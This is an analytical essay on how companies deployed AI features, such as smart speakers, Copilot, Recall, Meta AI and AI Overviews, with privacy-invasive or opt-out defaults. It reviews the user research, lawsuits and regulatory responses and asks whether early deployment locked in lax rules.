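Amazon released the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, in November 2014. Google Assistant and Apple's Siri work similarly, on phones as well as speakers. Although people chose to buy smart speakers, the companies decided whether to keep the recordings the speakers made, for how long, and who could listen to them.

### Wake words

A smart speaker has to listen all the time to respond to its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, explain that software on the speaker itself checks incoming sound for the wake word. When it detects the word, it sends the command that follows to the company's servers. Most speakers have a button that mutes the microphones.

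Voice assistants sometimes detect a wake word that nobody said. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wakes by mistake about once per million checks, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit against Amazon. That is two or three false wakes a month for each device. The device also sends Amazon a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word.

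Research with owners suggests that accidental recordings are more common than this. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers reviewed a random selection of their own recordings, and more than 10% were accidental. The typical participant had about 1,850 recordings from 14 months of use, so 10% would be very roughly 13 a month. The researchers had excluded recordings that the assistants recognised as mistakes, so the software had apparently treated these accidental ones as real commands. If Amazon's estimate relies on the same software, it is probably too low.

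In early 2019, Amazon and Google kept voice assistant recordings indefinitely unless the user found the right page and deleted them. These included deliberate requests, such as asking Alexa for the weather, and conversations that the speaker picked up by mistake. People recorded by mistake did not know they were being recorded, and some may have been guests who never agreed to it.

### The 2019 disclosures

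In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to and transcribing Alexa recordings. In July, a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, including 153 that the Assistant should never have made. Later that month, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical consultations, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had activated by accident. The companies used these reviews to correct speech recognition errors and said the reviews covered only a small share of recordings.

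Apple suspended human review of recordings worldwide in August and apologised. When it resumed the reviews that autumn, it kept audio only from users who opted in, and only its own employees listened. It still kept computer-generated transcripts of requests from users who had not opted in. Google paused its reviews in the EU after Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings. In September it promised that reviewers would listen only to recordings from users who had chosen, or confirmed, the setting that saves their audio.

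Amazon let users opt out of human review but left both review and storage on by default. It later added settings for deleting recordings automatically or not saving them at all, but users again had to find these themselves. At the time, Amazon had about 70% of the American smart speaker market, according to surveys that Malkin and colleagues cite. The company with the most speakers in homes therefore changed its defaults least. This fits the installed-base version of the lock-in hypothesis, but with only three companies to compare, it could easily be a coincidence.

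The disclosures seem to have made the public more worried. *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020), from the trade publication Voicebot, reported that 53% of American adults were moderately or very concerned about the privacy risks of smart speakers in January 2020, up from 46% a year earlier. Voicebot attributed the increase to the news about human reviewers. Other privacy scandals may have contributed, but people had not grown steadily less worried over five years of smart speakers.

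### What owners knew

Malkin and colleagues surveyed owners in February 2019, two months before the Bloomberg report. Only 48% knew the companies kept their recordings indefinitely, while 41% thought the companies saved them temporarily and 4% thought the companies didn't save them at all. Fifty-six percent did not know they could review their past recordings, and only about 8% had ever deleted any.

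The researchers made the questions concrete by building a browser extension that fetched up to five of each owner's recordings and asked about them one at a time. Participants considered it unacceptable for the company to keep the recording forever in 47% of cases. They objected to a computer program checking its quality in 15% of cases, to a human employee doing so in 31%, and to other companies using it for advertising in 65%.

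Yet 72% of the owners said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. Many said their requests were too boring to matter, and were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of their own. Their lack of concern also depended partly on not knowing what the company did. People could not get used to a practice they had never noticed, as was also the case with phone apps that collected data in the background.

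Most owners wanted a different default. About 78% said they would probably use a setting that deleted recordings automatically, and those who named a time limit typically wanted deletion after 28 days. Google introduced automatic deletion soon after the study, but users had to turn it on and could choose only three or 18 months, while nearly half of the participants had wanted less than three months. People's predictions about how they would use a new setting are unreliable, but the participants were probably less worried about privacy than most people, since they all already owned a speaker and had agreed to install a researcher's browser extension.

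### Does owning a speaker make people more accepting?

Owners could be less worried because they have got used to their speakers, or because worried people don't buy them. In the summer of 2017, Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 owners and 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided not to. Eight of the non-owners had decided against buying one mainly because of privacy or security. The other nine thought the speakers weren't useful enough. The study was small and local, and excluded people put off mainly by the price, so it can't show how common each reason is. But it does show that some of the difference between owners and non-owners exists before anyone buys a speaker. *Privacy Concerns about Smart Home Devices* also cites a larger survey by Liao and colleagues, who found that privacy affected whether people adopted voice assistants.

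Researchers know less about people who refuse these devices, partly because they are hard to find and recruit, as *Privacy Concerns about Smart Home Devices* (2022) points out.

Ownership may still have some effect. The owners in the interviews mostly trusted Amazon or Google, and Lau and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because they had to trust the company to use the speaker. Some reasoned that recording everything would take too much storage. One assumed that his speaker already recorded everything, and another said he wouldn't care if it did. Some of this looks like the digital resignation that Draper and Turow describe, and some like a deliberate trade of privacy for convenience. Even so, most participants disliked the idea of advertisers using their voice commands.

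*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) provides the best measure of the gap. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which the acceptability of an information flow depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and on what conditions. The researchers combined these elements into 3,840 possible flows, such as a sleep monitor sending audio of its owner to the manufacturer. Each of 1,731 American adults then rated 82 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

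Information flows with the owner's consent averaged between 0.58 and 1.38, depending on the recipient. Flows for advertising scored between −1.51 and −1.24, and flows of information that the recipient would store indefinitely scored between −1.53 and −0.87. Permission in a privacy policy raised scores slightly, but most such flows still scored below zero.

About 36% of the participants owned at least one smart home device. They were slightly more accepting than the others, but the gap was at most 0.17 points on this four-point range, and on average both groups found the same conditions acceptable. Owners were less accepting of indefinite storage, by 0.14 points. If people who mind less about privacy are more likely to buy these devices, some of the gap existed before the purchase, and the effect of ownership is even smaller. To separate the two, researchers would have to question the same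 people before and after they got a device, or give devices to people at random.

### Children's recordings

In May 2023, the US government accused Amazon of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 law whose rules let companies keep a child's personal information only for as long as reasonably necessary. Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings "indefinitely by default", according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The government also alleged that Amazon sometimes failed to delete recordings and location data when parents and other users asked.

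Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC objected that because children speak differently from adults, the recordings gave Amazon valuable data for training its algorithm but sacrificed children's privacy. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The court order required it to delete child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. It also barred Amazon from improving its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

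The government applied a limit on keeping children's recordings that Congress and the FTC had set without reference to smart speakers. It did not ask what parents had come to expect from Alexa, and five years of children using the device did not loosen the limit. Adults had no similar federal limit. For them, the order dealt with broken promises and ignored deletion requests but let Amazon keep storing recordings by default. The owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed also disliked permanent storage of their own recordings, so the difference in treatment came from the statute, not public opinion.

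### Accidental recordings in court

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri, and a judge gave final approval in 2025. Courthouse News reported that the settlement covered people whose private conversations Apple had obtained through an unintended Siri activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to delete individual recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining how to opt in to "Improve Siri", according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple had already made this programme opt-in after the 2019 disclosures, so the settlement did not change the default.

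A court gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement over Google Assistant on 13 October 2026. Users alleged that the assistant had recorded them without a wake word and that Google had sent recordings to contractors without permission. *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2026) adds that they objected to receiving targeted advertising as a result. Google denied wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Device buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56, and people who claimed only for a loss of privacy can expect about $2 to $10. Before the settlement, the judge had let only the buyers sue as a group, for breach of contract and unfair competition.

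Neither case challenged the constant listening that makes a wake word possible. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) describes the wake word as a privacy safeguard that allegedly failed. The listening itself may have gone unchallenged because sound that the speaker checks and discards never reaches the company, which gives users little to sue over. This explanation is simpler than lock-in, the idea that the always-on microphone is now so familiar that nobody thinks to object.

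Amazon has fought its case instead of settling. In March 2026, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Amazon had not deceived customers about false wakes, because it had disclosed them when people registered a device. The court also counted details in Amazon's online FAQs, whether or not customers had read them. It assumed that some of Amazon's other statements, about keeping false wakes and deleting recordings, had been misleading. The claims based on those statements also failed, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that they had read them.

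The ruling also cited an earlier case in which a court dismissed a complaint about Amazon using Alexa voice data for advertising, because Amazon's policies allowed for it. People in the surveys found advertising among the least acceptable uses. Under this test, a company can lawfully do something that most of its customers object to, as long as it discloses this somewhere accessible.

People who live with an Alexa device that somebody else registered may have a stronger case. The judge, Robert Lasnik, allowed some of them to pursue wiretapping claims over false wakes. Amazon argued that it was unreasonable for them to expect the device not to intercept their conversations. According to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action*, Lasnik left a jury to decide whether they should have known. If the jury bases its decision on what people would predict,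 Amazon's defence will become stronger as more people learn about false wakes. Of the voice assistant cases, this one shows most clearly how familiarity could weaken people's legal protection, but no jury has yet accepted the argument.

Illinois again differs, because its biometric privacy law requires written consent whatever people expect. In November 2025, a federal judge allowed about 1.2 million Alexa users there to sue as a group over voiceprints, which Amazon uses to recognise who is speaking (discussed in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, 2025). At the law's minimum of $1,000 each, Amazon could owe $1.2 billion. Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated) reports that the case had not settled by early October 2026 and that mediation was due at the end of that month. Similar lawsuits may become rarer, because in August 2026 Amazon changed its terms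 to bar class actions and treated continued use of any of its services as acceptance (TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue*, 2026).

### Generative assistants

From 2021, some Echo owners could set the device to process their speech itself, so that Amazon never received the audio. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the company explained that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on its cloud servers, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the option. Amazon moved those customers to a setting called "Don't save recordings", under which it receives the audio but deletes it after processing. People who choose that setting lose Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025).

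The 0.03% figure is weak evidence of how many people wanted the option, because it worked only in English on three models in the United States, and customers had to find it and turn it on. Most of the owners in the 2019 survey had not known about the page for reviewing their recordings. A company that makes a privacy setting hard to find can later cite its low use as a reason to remove it. Amazon could remove the option without a regulator relaxing any rule, because no rule had required the company to offer it.

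Smart speakers are now common in homes. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 35% of American adults had one. Most American adults also expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so the spread of these devices has evidently not led to widespread trust.

Amazon's newest devices go further than the Echo because they are designed to listen to conversations. In October 2026, the company announced a wearable and a phone attachment from Bee, a start-up it had bought the year before. The devices turn the owner's everyday conversations into summaries and reminders. Amazon (2026) says that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it. *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Bee can also suggest products that people mention in conversation, but only to subscribers who opt in. These defaults are stricter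 than the Echo's were in 2019, when Amazon kept recordings indefinitely. But Bee is meant to capture conversations that would have counted as accidental recordings on an Echo, and the opt-in for shopping suggestions applies only to the owner, not to the people the owner talks to.

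## How have users and authorities responded to default-on AI?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the few available figures on how many people turn AI off when they can do it with one switch. In December 2025, its new chief executive talked in interviews about bringing AI into Firefox, and many users reacted angrily. Mozilla hurried to finish a settings page called AI Controls, which it released in February 2026. One switch turns off all of Firefox's AI features, including ones Mozilla adds later, and people can also turn off individual features, such as translation or the chatbot sidebar.

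In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), admits that "almost nobody used" the option to turn AI off. In the months after its release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. They were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI than features like translation, which many people don't think of as AI.

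### Why so few people used the switch

The other 96% or so don't necessarily approve of AI in their browser. Many of Firefox's AI features do nothing until someone uses them. The chatbot sidebar, for example, stays empty until the user opens it and picks a chatbot. The 96% therefore includes people who dislike chatbots and ignore the sidebar, as well as people who use it every day.

The figures don't show that people are indifferent, either. A person could object to AI quite strongly and still not bother with the settings page, because turning off a feature that was already idle achieves too little to justify even that small effort. Some users will never have heard of the page. Others may have left Firefox before February, or turned the features off earlier through its advanced settings. Firefox also has well over 100 million desktop users, so 1% is more than a million people.

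The share of the page's visitors who left everything on would be more informative, because they at least knew they had a choice. Asking everyone, as Apple does with app tracking, would be better still. Many more iPhone users refused tracking when asked than had turned on the earlier setting that limited it. Firefox's AI features are much less intrusive than tracking, so fewer people would probably refuse them, but the 1% figure doesn't show how many would.

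Enzor-DeMeo agrees that it would be a mistake to conclude that people love AI, and cites Pew's finding that most Americans distrust the companies developing it. He concludes that people care most about being able to opt out. This is plausible, since people can value an option they never use, but low use of the switch is equally compatible with people not valuing it. To test his conclusion, Mozilla could tell a random half of its users about the switch and see whether they come to trust Firefox more than the rest.

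### How interfaces push AI

Few companies make AI as easy to ignore as Firefox does. Beignon and colleagues sorted the interface changes they collected into two strategies. The first is to give AI features the best positions on the screen, at the expense of everything else. A pop-up and a banner for an AI feature took up more than half of a LinkedIn page. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered its AI assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar and a pop-up tip, and again whenever the user selected text. In Photoshop, people who closed an announcement about a generative AI feature immediately got another about the same feature.

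Refusing is often harder than accepting. When YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, viewers could apparently turn the dubbing off only one video at a time. Other apps offered only "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment". These designs wear down people who would have refused, which makes usage figures even harder to interpret.

The other strategy is to present AI in ways that make it hard to criticise. Companies present AI features as magic, using sparks and purple gradients, or as assistants, with names such as "Copilot" and "Companion". Qwant, a French search engine, advertised a "flash" answer written by AI that appeared long after the ordinary results. Beignon and colleagues argue that nobody can easily say a magical tool has failed, because the company never specified what it was for. Presenting AI as an assistant suggests that a bad answer is the user's fault for giving bad instructions.

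*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this last point. In this small study, 20 students used the Copilot assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. They also trusted answers more when they came with citations, but felt no need to check the citations. If other users react the same way, companies will receive fewer complaints than the faults in their features warrant.

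Seymour and colleagues also argue that AI tools have set their own norms by making AI the easiest or default option. They ask what a university's ban on AI in an assignment means when Word has a built-in text generator. Their argument is close to the lock-in hypothesis, but their study did not test it. They told participants to begin each task with Copilot, so the results can't show whether people would have used it unprompted.

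Beignon and colleagues did not study how users responded. They object to AI features mainly on environmental grounds, because more use means data centres need more energy and water. They concede that most of these designs are not deceptive in the usual sense, since people know they are using AI and suffer no immediate loss, such as an accidental purchase. This matters for regulation because laws against deceptive design mostly assume that somebody has been misled.

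### Complaints

People who leave AI features on may still complain about them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious worry about it. Complaints that employers were adopting AI too early grew over the period.

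The study is better evidence of what people complain about than of how many are unhappy. The researchers deliberately chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest proportion of such posts, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. When two researchers checked 50 posts the model had flagged, only about 70% described harm from AI. If that rate held for the whole collection, the true total would be nearer 400,000.

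The complaints about workplaces suggest that usage figures don't show whether people want the AI they use. An office worker often can't remove an AI assistant her employer has bought, and her manager may expect her to use it. The company that makes the assistant will count her as an active user. Because her use is evidence of her employer's wishes, a regulator would have to ask her whether she wants the assistant.

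Some people want to turn AI off but don't know how. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published a guide for them, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). In it, EFF insists that people should always be able to opt out of having their data used for training, but says only that "it'd really be nice" to be able to remove the features themselves. EFF has long argued for opt-in consent in privacy law, so the guide doesn't represent everything it wants. But the guide treats AI as on unless people act, and a group that is busy helping people deal with that default may find it harder to campaign for changing it.

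### Features that companies withdrew

Companies have sometimes retreated quickly from default-on AI. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows laptops that would take a screenshot every few seconds and let owners search everything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default and stressed that the screenshots would never leave the laptop.

Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall stored the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database, where malicious software could copy it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked Microsoft to explain its safeguards. On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on, and that it would encrypt the database. A week later, it removed Recall from the laptops' launch. Microsoft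 released the feature to the public in April 2025 as an opt-in. Ordinary customers therefore never had the default-on version, and Microsoft had no existing users to disappoint by changing it.

Some objections remained after Recall became opt-in, because when someone turns it on, it can still record messages from people who haven't agreed to this. Smart speakers raise a similar problem for their owners' guests. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal added a setting, on by default, that blocks Recall from capturing its chats.

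In July 2026, Google also withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta withdrew an Instagram photo tool after a week, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026). The Instagram tool had been on by default. Iowa Public Radio described it as paused, so Meta may bring it back.

### Features that stayed

Other features have remained despite ridicule and anger. Google began showing AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above its American search results in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing examples of Google advising people to put glue on pizza or eat rocks. Google reduced the number of searches that triggered a summary and restricted its use of jokes and forum posts as sources, but kept the summaries on by default. A year later, it reported that the summaries had more than two billion monthly users. People can filter their results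 to show only web links, but they have to do so for each search.

Snapchat gave its assistant, My AI, to all its users in April 2023 and pinned it above their conversations. According to the analytics company Sensor Tower, 75% of the app's US reviews over the following week gave it one star, up from 35% in the first three months of that year. The ICO investigated whether Snapchat's owner, Snap, had properly assessed the risks to children, and closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment. Snap kept My AI in the app, and Meta also kept its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar.

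A feature's importance to the company may explain its survival better than users' anger or serious mistakes do. My AI survived even though few features have had a worse reception, and AI Overviews survived despite making many serious mistakes. Google feared losing searches to chatbots, and Snap and Meta wanted people to talk to an assistant inside their own apps. But Recall doesn't fit this explanation, because Microsoft gave way even though the feature was the main attraction of its new laptops.

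The kind of fault also matters. Google could improve bad summaries gradually while leaving the feature on, and each mistake affected one search. Recall's weakness could have exposed months of passwords, messages and bank details in one theft, and a researcher could demonstrate it on a single laptop. A company can't dismiss such a demonstration as a matter of taste, as it can with complaints that a feature is annoying.

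Companies had also tested the surviving features on volunteers. Google offered its AI summaries to people who signed up for a year before the general launch, and Snap tried My AI on paying subscribers for about two months. Recall had no public trial before Microsoft announced it, so outside researchers found its faults while it was under public scrutiny. Testing on volunteers removes some faults and gives a company evidence that some people like the feature, which makes it easier to keep the feature when others object.

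All three retreats came within weeks of the announcement or launch, before people had come to rely on the feature. This timing fits the installed-base version of the lock-in hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies notice their worst mistakes quickly. A company dropping a popular default after several years would help distinguish these explanations. Facebook did that with face recognition, but only after large legal settlements and a regulator's order. Half a dozen well-known cases aren't enough to decide between them, especially since companies probably remove many unpopular features without anyone reporting it.

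### The plan Microsoft didn't mention

When Microsoft added Copilot to its 365 office software for home users in Australia, it raised the annual price of the personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the family plan from A$139 to A$179. It told subscribers whose plans renewed automatically that they could pay the new price or cancel. A third option, the Classic plan, kept the old features at the old price without Copilot, but subscribers learned of it only if they clicked "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page.

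Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading roughly 2.7 million customers. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones. Customers had helped to uncover this by complaining to the regulator and sharing their experiences on Reddit. If all 2.7 million paid the increase, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year, much of it from people who let their subscription renew.

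Ten days after the case began, Microsoft emailed subscribers to apologise for a lack of clarity and offer refunds, according to AAP's *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds*. A copy of the email on Microsoft Learn (2025), the company's support site, limits the refund to people who received the email and switched to the Classic plan by the end of 2025. The number who switched would be a rare measure of how many had been paying for Copilot only because they didn't know they could refuse it. It would be too low because some people will have ignored the email, although people who switched for the refund would inflate it slightly.

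No judgment has been reported in the Australian case. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if a court can't work out that benefit, 30% of Microsoft's turnover during the breach period. The ACCC also wants compensation for customers.

Authorities elsewhere have reacted differently to the same practice. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate, according to Consumer NZ, the consumer group that had complained. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 29 July 2026 but has not announced a finding. The investigation concerns the same obscured Classic plan, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). New Zealanders and Australians had lived with the change for equally long and presumably felt much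 the same about it, so their regulators' different responses probably reflect priorities and budgets more than public expectations.

None of these authorities objects to Microsoft adding Copilot to everyone's plan. If Microsoft's emails had mentioned the Classic plan, which was cheaper and had no AI, the ACCC would have no case of this kind, and most subscribers might still have let the more expensive plan renew. The case could also have some effect on defaults. A company that has to disclose a cheaper version without AI gives people an easy way to refuse the AI and shows everyone else how much it adds to the price. In Australia, it added A$50 a year to the personal plan.

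### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Italy's competition authority came closest to challenging a default directly. In July 2025, it began investigating whether Meta had abused its dominant position by building its AI assistant into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority suspected that Meta was steering WhatsApp's users towards its assistant instead of competing on quality. It also worried that users might become dependent on the assistant as it learned more about them.

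In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, from the system that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. The Italian authority widened its investigation to cover the ban, and in December ordered Meta to suspend it in Italy while the case continued. The order did not require Meta to remove its own assistant from the search bar. The authority had given itself until 31 December 2026 to finish the case.

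The European Commission opened a separate investigation in December 2025. Competition commissioner Ribera explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that, until January 2026, WhatsApp users could talk to Meta's assistant or to others such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as a ban. In May, Meta offered them free access for one month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

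On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. It was only the second time the Commission had issued such a temporary order under the current competition rules, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta said it would appeal and complained that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other huge companies a paid product for free.

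The Commission later published its full reasoning. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation is still open.

Here too, an existing practice became the baseline, but it worked against Meta. Meta had let rivals use the system, so the Commission could treat the ban as a refusal of access to something "previously open to third parties". If Meta had excluded other assistants from the beginning, the Commission would have found it harder to order Meta to give them access. Companies that open a service to attract others may find it difficult to close, just as regulators may find it difficult to withdraw a feature that people use.

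The Commission also acted early for the reason Collingridge gave. Commissioner Teresa Ribera said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Waiting for certainty would have given Meta AI several years as the only assistant in an app that hundreds of millions of Europeans use. So the Commission takes the risk of entrenchment seriously when competitors are the ones shut out.

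The Commission has not shown the same urgency for users who want no assistant at all. Ribera said the order preserved people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them". But Meta still chooses the first assistant for everyone, because its own is in the search bar and people have to look for the others. Research on defaults suggests that many WhatsApp users will never add a second assistant, so restored access may do less for competition than the Commission hopes.

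### Publishers and AI search

The UK has given publishers an opt-out. AI summaries draw on text from other websites, and readers who get an answer from Google may never visit the source. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% where it didn't. Summaries appear more often for some kinds of question than others, so they may not have caused the whole difference.

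Publishers had little practical way to keep their text out of Google's AI summaries. They had to either remove extracts of it from ordinary search results too or block Google entirely. Most British searches go through Google, so hardly any publishers could risk losing readers that way.

In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features and to credit their content more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). The CMA used powers it gained in October 2025, when it gave Google "strategic market status" in search. The requirement protects publishers who opt out from losing their place in ordinary results, but Google can still use a publisher's work in its AI summaries until the publisher objects. It doesn't give people a new way to turn the summaries off when they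 search.

Publishers may hesitate to use even this right to opt out. They might all be better off if they withdrew together, but a newspaper that withdraws alone loses a mention without gaining many readers, because Google can write the summary from its competitors' articles. If few publishers opt out, Google may present that as evidence that they are satisfied, but it would be no better evidence than Firefox's 1%.

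### Sexual images

The strictest recent measure is the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It followed a scandal on X, which in late December 2025 added a button that let people edit any image on the network with Grok, its built-in AI, whether or not the poster had agreed. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

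X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. X then blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and legislators who were already amending the AI Act added a ban on systems designed to make such images or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent these images. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and a violation can cost them up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

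Requiring users to opt in would not have helped here, because the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photographs would have opted in. The women in the photographs needed a choice, but X had enabled editing of their pictures without asking them. Legislators could have required X to get each poster's consent before anyone edited her image, but that would not have protected people whose pictures someone else had posted. A ban on the resulting images applies no matter who posted the original.

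The scandal is also good evidence against a strong version of lock-in, in which widespread use makes legislators more tolerant. After millions of images were made in under two weeks, legislators wrote a new prohibition within months, in the same amending law that delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They probably acted quickly in large part because the harm was obvious, had identifiable victims and had almost no public defenders. Any harm from AI summaries and chatbot buttons has none of these features.

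### Has anyone required opt-in?

None of the authorities in the table has ordered a company to make an AI feature opt-in.

| Target | Action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The default itself | Italian investigation into Meta building its assistant into WhatsApp | Due to end by 31 December 2026 |
| Misleading sale | Australian case over Copilot in Microsoft 365 | In court, no judgment reported |
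| Misleading sale | UK investigation into the same practice | Opened July 2026, no finding announced |
| Competition | Italian order to suspend WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants | Temporary order made in December 2025 |
| Competition | EU order to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp | Temporary order made in June 2026, main case open |
| Data use | UK requirement that Google let publishers opt out of AI search features | Imposed June 2026 |
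| Harmful output | EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent | Compliance due by 2 December 2026 |

Some actions belong in more than one row. The UK requirement on AI search, for example, rests on competition powers but changes how Google may use other people's work. Ordinary users were most annoyed that an assistant had appeared in their app and they couldn't remove it. Only the Italian investigation started from that complaint, but its only order so far protects rival companies.

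Authorities have also not required companies to get opt-in consent before training AI on personal data. In the summer of 2024, X users discovered a default-on setting that let the company train Grok on their posts. Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court in August, and X agreed to stop using European posts it had collected between May and August. Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's training in July 2024, then allowed it to resume after Meta promised to inform people and make objecting easier. The Cologne court likewise relied partly on users' chance to object when it allowed Meta's training in Europe.

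Companies sometimes ask users before turning on AI features, as Microsoft now does with Recall and Google does with Gmail's smart features in some countries. Microsoft made Recall opt-in before launch because of bad publicity and questions from the ICO, without any order or legal enforcement. This is the clearest case of a new AI feature moving from default-on to opt-in.

One reason authorities haven't gone further is that the laws they enforce were written for other problems. Consumer law deals with misleading statements, competition law with the treatment of rivals, and data protection law with personal information. An unwanted AI button may violate none of them if it is truthfully labelled, doesn't exclude competitors and collects no data until someone presses it. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate people or seriously impair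 their ability to choose freely, but no authority has yet decided whether an assistant that users can't remove does that.

Beignon and colleagues suggest a different protection for people who chose a product partly because of what it didn't do. At each update, the company would have to let them carry on as before without losing anything. Microsoft's Classic plan offered Australians almost exactly this, but the ACCC alleges that Microsoft didn't tell them about it. Nothing obliges Microsoft to keep offering the plan, and the ACCC warned subscribers that Microsoft had full control over the available options and prices and could change them at any time.

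## What evidence would show that deployment fixed the rules?

Lock-in would explain why no authority has ordered a company to make an AI feature opt-in, but there are several other possible explanations. To choose between them, researchers would have to estimate what the rules would have been without the early deployment.

The rule might have been stricter if the company had launched the feature later, after legislators had considered it, or if it had launched on the same day but left the feature off until people turned it on. One could be true without the other. If Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp as an opt-in, it would still have spent the money and announced the product, but far fewer people would have used it. If a late launch would have led to a stricter rule but an opt-in launch would not, then the early release affected the rule, rather than the default.

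Researchers can't observe what rule a legislature would have written if a feature had not been switched on by default. They have to compare against another country, period or feature, and the comparison works only if both cases would have ended up with the same rule under the same deployment.

### Other reasons for lax rules

Companies may launch features where the authorities already tolerate them, in which case lax rules cause deployment. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) documents how platform companies have often adapted to local regulations and offered different services in different places. Companies can also adapt default settings to regulation. When Google introduced a single control for Gmail's "smart features" in 2020, its product manager wrote that the design reflected user research and regulators' emphasis on clear choices (Manoharan, 2020, *New settings for smart features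 and personalization in Gmail*).

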